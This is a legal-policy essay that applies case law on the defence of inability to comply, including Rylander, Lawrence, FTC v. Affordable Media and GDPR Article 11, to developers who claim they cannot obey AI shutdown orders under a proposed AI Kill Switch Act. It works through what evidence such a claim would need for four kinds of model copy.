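In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant who said he could not obey a court order had the burden of producing evidence of his present inability. The order required Rylander to give the tax authorities the records of two companies of which he was president. He swore that he did not have them but refused to answer the government's questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge was right to disregard a denial the government could not test. The right to silence might excuse Rylander from answering, but it could not substitute for evidence. He also could not argue that he had lacked the records when the court issued its order, because he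 could have raised that point then.

A developer would have the same difficulty if its chief engineer swore that a shutdown was impossible and the company then refused to let anyone question her or examine the system. A judge can keep documents confidential if the company objects that the diagrams contain trade secrets. Under the rule on timing, a developer that already knows it cannot comply should say so while the court is still considering the order.

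*Rylander* does not decide who must persuade the judge once the defendant has produced some evidence. Later courts have often asked defendants to do more than produce evidence. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied *Rylander* to a defendant named Chabot and said he had to "establish" his inability. In *Hicks v. Feiock*, a child support case, the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* argued that a state may make a civil contempt defendant demonstrate inability, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1988. The Justice Department's archived manual *Defenses—Inability Versus Refusal to Comply* also puts the burden on the defendant in criminal contempt, at least after some initial showing. A developer facing contempt might therefore have to persuade the judge as well as produce evidence.

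### When the defendant caused the inability

Courts are much less sympathetic to people who choose to make themselves unable to comply. Paul Lay, a coal mine operator, failed to do court-ordered repair work and said he could not afford it. The trial court found that he had deliberately made himself unable to pay by transferring property and money to his family. In *United States of America v. Paul Lay* (1985), the Sixth Circuit cited earlier authority that self-induced inability is no defence to contempt.

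In January 1991, Stephan Lawrence put about $7 million into an offshore trust. Two months later he lost a $20.4 million arbitration. The trust was later amended to end his benefits if he went bankrupt and to prevent him from using his powers under duress. When a bankruptcy court ordered him to hand over the money in 1999, he said he had no control over it. The court fined him $10,000 a day and sent him to jail.

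The Eleventh Circuit's *In Re Stephan Jay Lawrence* (2002) upheld the decision for two reasons. Lawrence still had control, because he could appoint new trustees who could make him a beneficiary again. And even if compliance had been impossible, that would have been no defence, because he had created the obstacle himself, even though he did so years before the case.

In *FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC* (1999), the Ninth Circuit was more cautious about a similar trust in the Cook Islands. It doubted that defendants could rely on an inability they had created themselves, but it did not decide the point because the defendants had not proved that they were unable to comply. They had to explain "categorically and in detail" why they could not bring the money back. The court set an especially high burden for people who had designed a structure to defeat court orders, because their attempts to comply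 might be a pretence.

These decisions are hard to reconcile with part of *Maggio*, where the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that even reprehensible conduct does not justify ordering someone to do the impossible. A court can punish the conduct separately if it was a crime. In his dissent in *Rylander*, Justice Thurgood Marshall read the earlier cases to mean that present inability is a defence to civil contempt even for someone who wrongly failed to act when they still could. The disagreement is partly about the purpose of contempt. Refusing the defence may discourage people from creating obstacles, but it cannot make the defendant perform an impossible act.

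Lawrence's own case shows the limits of coercion. The Eleventh Circuit told the bankruptcy court to review his detention regularly and release him if it became clear that he would never comply. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, he left prison in December 2006, after about six and a quarter years, when a court found that jail no longer had any coercive effect.

Applied literally to AI, the Eleventh Circuit's rule would deny the defence to any developer that had published its weights. But Lawrence hid money from a creditor he expected to face, whereas most developers publish weights so others can use and study them. It would be fairer to ask whether the developer could have foreseen the danger and the need for a shutdown when it published. A developer that released weights after its own tests showed that the model could attack hospitals would have a poor excuse, while one that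 published a harmless-looking model in 2023, before anyone found a dangerous use for it, would have a much better one.

### A European rule that accepts inability

EU data protection law also requires a company to demonstrate its inability, but is less strict about the cause. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them, or have it corrected or deleted. A company that holds records without names may not know which ones belong to the person asking. Article 11(2) releases it from most of these duties if it "is able to demonstrate" that it cannot identify the person. The company must also tell the person that it cannot identify them, if possible.

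Suppose a shop counts visitors with sensors and stores each visit under a random number. A customer asks for her records. To rely on the exemption, the shop has to show that nothing in its systems connects her to a number. If she supplies a receipt showing her number, the shop can find her records and the exemption no longer applies to her.

The shop cannot identify people because it chose not to collect their names, and the GDPR does not penalize that choice. Under Article 11(1), a company need not keep or acquire identifying information just to comply with the regulation, since collecting more data would defeat the purpose of a privacy law.

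A shutdown law could use the same approach for selective orders. A developer that had never collected its users' nationality could plead inability, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but it would have to show that it could not work out their nationality from billing records or other data it already held. If the authority then supplied a list of accounts, the developer would have to cut them off. The approach is less suitable for a total shutdown, because leaving out an emergency switch does not usually protect users the way collecting less personal data does.

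### Pleading inability under the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, provides no defence for developers who cannot shut a system down. A developer in that position would have to rely on several provisions that Congress seems to intend for other purposes.

The phrase "as soon as practicable" applies to preserving records, notifying users and confirming compliance, but not directly to the shutdown. A developer could argue that if it only has to confirm the shutdown as soon as practicable, it doesn't have to complete the shutdown any sooner. That argument might help a company waiting a day for its reseller to act, but not one that can never comply.

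The government's audit also would not test a company's claim that it cannot comply with an order, because the audit begins only once the company confirms that it has carried the order out. The Department of Homeland Security could still demand documents and testimony, but the bill does not require it to. Congress could close this gap by also requiring an inspection when a company says it cannot comply.

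The company could first make its case in the 48-hour petition. The petition does not suspend the order, so a company that could not comply would be in breach while it waited for an answer. It should still petition on this ground, because a court might later apply something like the rule in *Rylander* and refuse to hear a claim that the company could have raised earlier.

The department can impose a fine only after offering a hearing. In formal hearings, federal law normally puts the burden of proof on the side seeking the penalty, but the bill does not say whether these hearings would be formal or who would have to prove that a shutdown was impossible. Culpability and good-faith efforts affect the amount, so a developer whose weights were stolen could expect a smaller fine than one that never built a shutdown switch. The department could also choose not to fine the developer whose weights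 were stolen, although that developer would still have violated the Act.

The 30-day grace period for technical defects is more useful. If a software fault stopped the shutdown command from reaching one data centre, the developer could repair it and escape liability. Developers can't make a comparable repair to a published model. A system designed without any shutdown mechanism also probably has no "defect", since it works as its designers intended.

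Once the capability rule is in force, a developer that proves it cannot stop its hosted model also proves that it has broken that rule, and could face a second charge. The maximum daily fine for breaking the rule is a tenth of the maximum for defying an order. If the department accepted inability as an excuse for defying an order, a company that did not want to stop its model could reduce its maximum fine by convincing the department that it was unable to. The company should therefore have to prove that it is unable to stop the model.

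The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue. If a judge then ordered the company to stop the model and the company failed to, the ordinary law of contempt would apply, including the inability defence.

### What would count as evidence

A developer cannot prove that every conceivable way of stopping a model would fail, but it can list the ways that might work and show what happens with each. For a copy in a customer's data centre, these would include remote log-in, software updates, expiring licence keys, the customer's contract and a phone call to the customer. The Eleventh Circuit required Lawrence to show that he had made "in good faith all reasonable efforts" to comply, which is a more practical test than logical impossibility.

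Architecture records are the natural starting point because they show where the copies are, how requests reach them and who can change the settings. Records made before the dispute are more credible than a diagram the company's lawyers commissioned afterwards, but they can also damage the company's case. In both trust cases, the courts read the trust documents and found powers that the defendants had played down. The Andersons, for example, could have ended the supposed emergency blocking their money by certifying that it did not exist. Similarly, a developer's engineers might have forgotten that its contract with a hospital gives it the right to suspend the software.

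The company's past conduct may reveal more than its documents. The Ninth Circuit noted that the Andersons had obtained more than $1 million from their trust to pay taxes, which made it hard to believe that they could not get at the money. When the regulator revealed that they held a supervisory role over the trust, they immediately tried to resign from it, and the court inferred that they knew the role gave them control. A developer that updated the hospital's copy last month, or that suspends customers who do not pay, would have to explain why it cannot shut that copy down.

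Logs record what the developer tried after receiving the order, and when, so they would reveal a 23-hour delay in contacting its reseller. Lawrence's last-minute attempt to appoint the bankruptcy trustee to run his trust did not count as a reasonable effort, partly because he must have known that the existing trustees would ignore it. But the developer usually writes its own logs, so an authority should compare them with records from the cloud provider or the customer.

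A drill can support either side. If a company successfully cut off one country in a drill three months ago and now says it cannot, it will need to explain what has changed. A failed drill supports its claim that it cannot comply, but also shows that it knew about the problem. If it then spent the three months trying to build the missing control, it appears to have acted in good faith, but if it did nothing, its inability to comply is at least partly its own fault.

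An independent test is the strongest evidence, because outside engineers with full access can try to carry out the order themselves. If they fail, that is much more persuasive than a statement from the company, though it does not prove that compliance is impossible. A senior officer's certificate adds little unless a test supports it, as Knight Capital's inadequate annual review showed. In an emergency, the authority may have to accept a quick inspection on the first day and a full test later.

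### One order and four kinds of copy

Suppose people in Portugal are using an imaginary AI model called Heron to attack hospitals. A Portuguese authority lawfully orders Heron's developer to cut off everyone in the country within 24 hours. By the deadline, the developer has blocked connections from Portuguese internet addresses to its own service and claims it can do no more.

| Copy of Heron | The authority must prove ability | The developer must produce evidence, then the authority must persuade | The ability to cut off a country is a condition of offering the model |
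|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | The authority can test direct connections but will struggle with users of other companies' apps | The developer must disclose which business customers serve Portugal, and may lose if it could have restricted them | The developer is in breach if it cannot achieve the required level of blocking |
| Cloud reseller | The authority probably loses unless it obtains the contract | The developer must produce the contract and its request to the reseller | The developer is in breach if it never secured the reseller's cooperation |
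| Customer's own data centre | The authority probably loses | The developer probably wins if it has no remote access and no right to demand a stop | The developer is in breach from delivery, unless the law accepts a customer's promise to act |
| Downloadable weights | The authority loses | The developer wins, unless the law rejects self-created inability | The developer is in breach from publication, unless the condition covers only copies it controls |

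Officials in Lisbon can check the API block by sending their own requests. Some people in Portugal will still get through with a VPN, and others through an app whose Irish maker sends all its requests from Dublin. The developer cannot see which of the app's requests come from Portugal, but it could tell the Irish company to block users there by the deadline or lose access. This would stop the app's users in Portugal but might also cut off people in Ireland. The developer would then be arguing that compliance is too burdensome rather than impossible, and the authority would have to decide whether the danger justified the burden.

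A capability condition for hosted models should set a measurable target. No developer can identify every VPN user, so without a target a regulator could find almost any hosted service in breach. The law could, for example, require a developer to block 99 per cent of test connections from a named country within 24 hours, which an inspector could check before release.

The developer may have no access to the servers that run the reseller's copies, but the reseller can probably block a country easily. If the contract lets the developer demand this, the developer must do so promptly and follow up. If it does not, the authority must also send an order to the reseller, assuming the law covers resellers. Making the developer prove its inability is still worthwhile, because the authority will see from the contract who can act.

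Suppose a Portuguese hospital group runs Heron in its own data centre, with no connection to the developer. Anthropic has said that it is in a similar position once the Defense Department deploys Claude. The developer could support its plea with the delivery records, the contract and an inspection of the hospital's network. If the copy turned out to check a licence server every night, the plea would fail, because the developer could refuse to renew the licence. A capability condition would have required such a mechanism, or at least a promise from the hospital to obey an order. The mechanism would be hard to justify for a hospital that cannot risk losing the software during surgery.

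Neither side has much to prove about downloadable weights, because everyone can see that the developer published them. A developer that had not even closed its download page to Portuguese users could not claim to have made all reasonable efforts. Otherwise, the result depends on whether the law excuses an inability to shut the model down that the developer created by publishing the weights.
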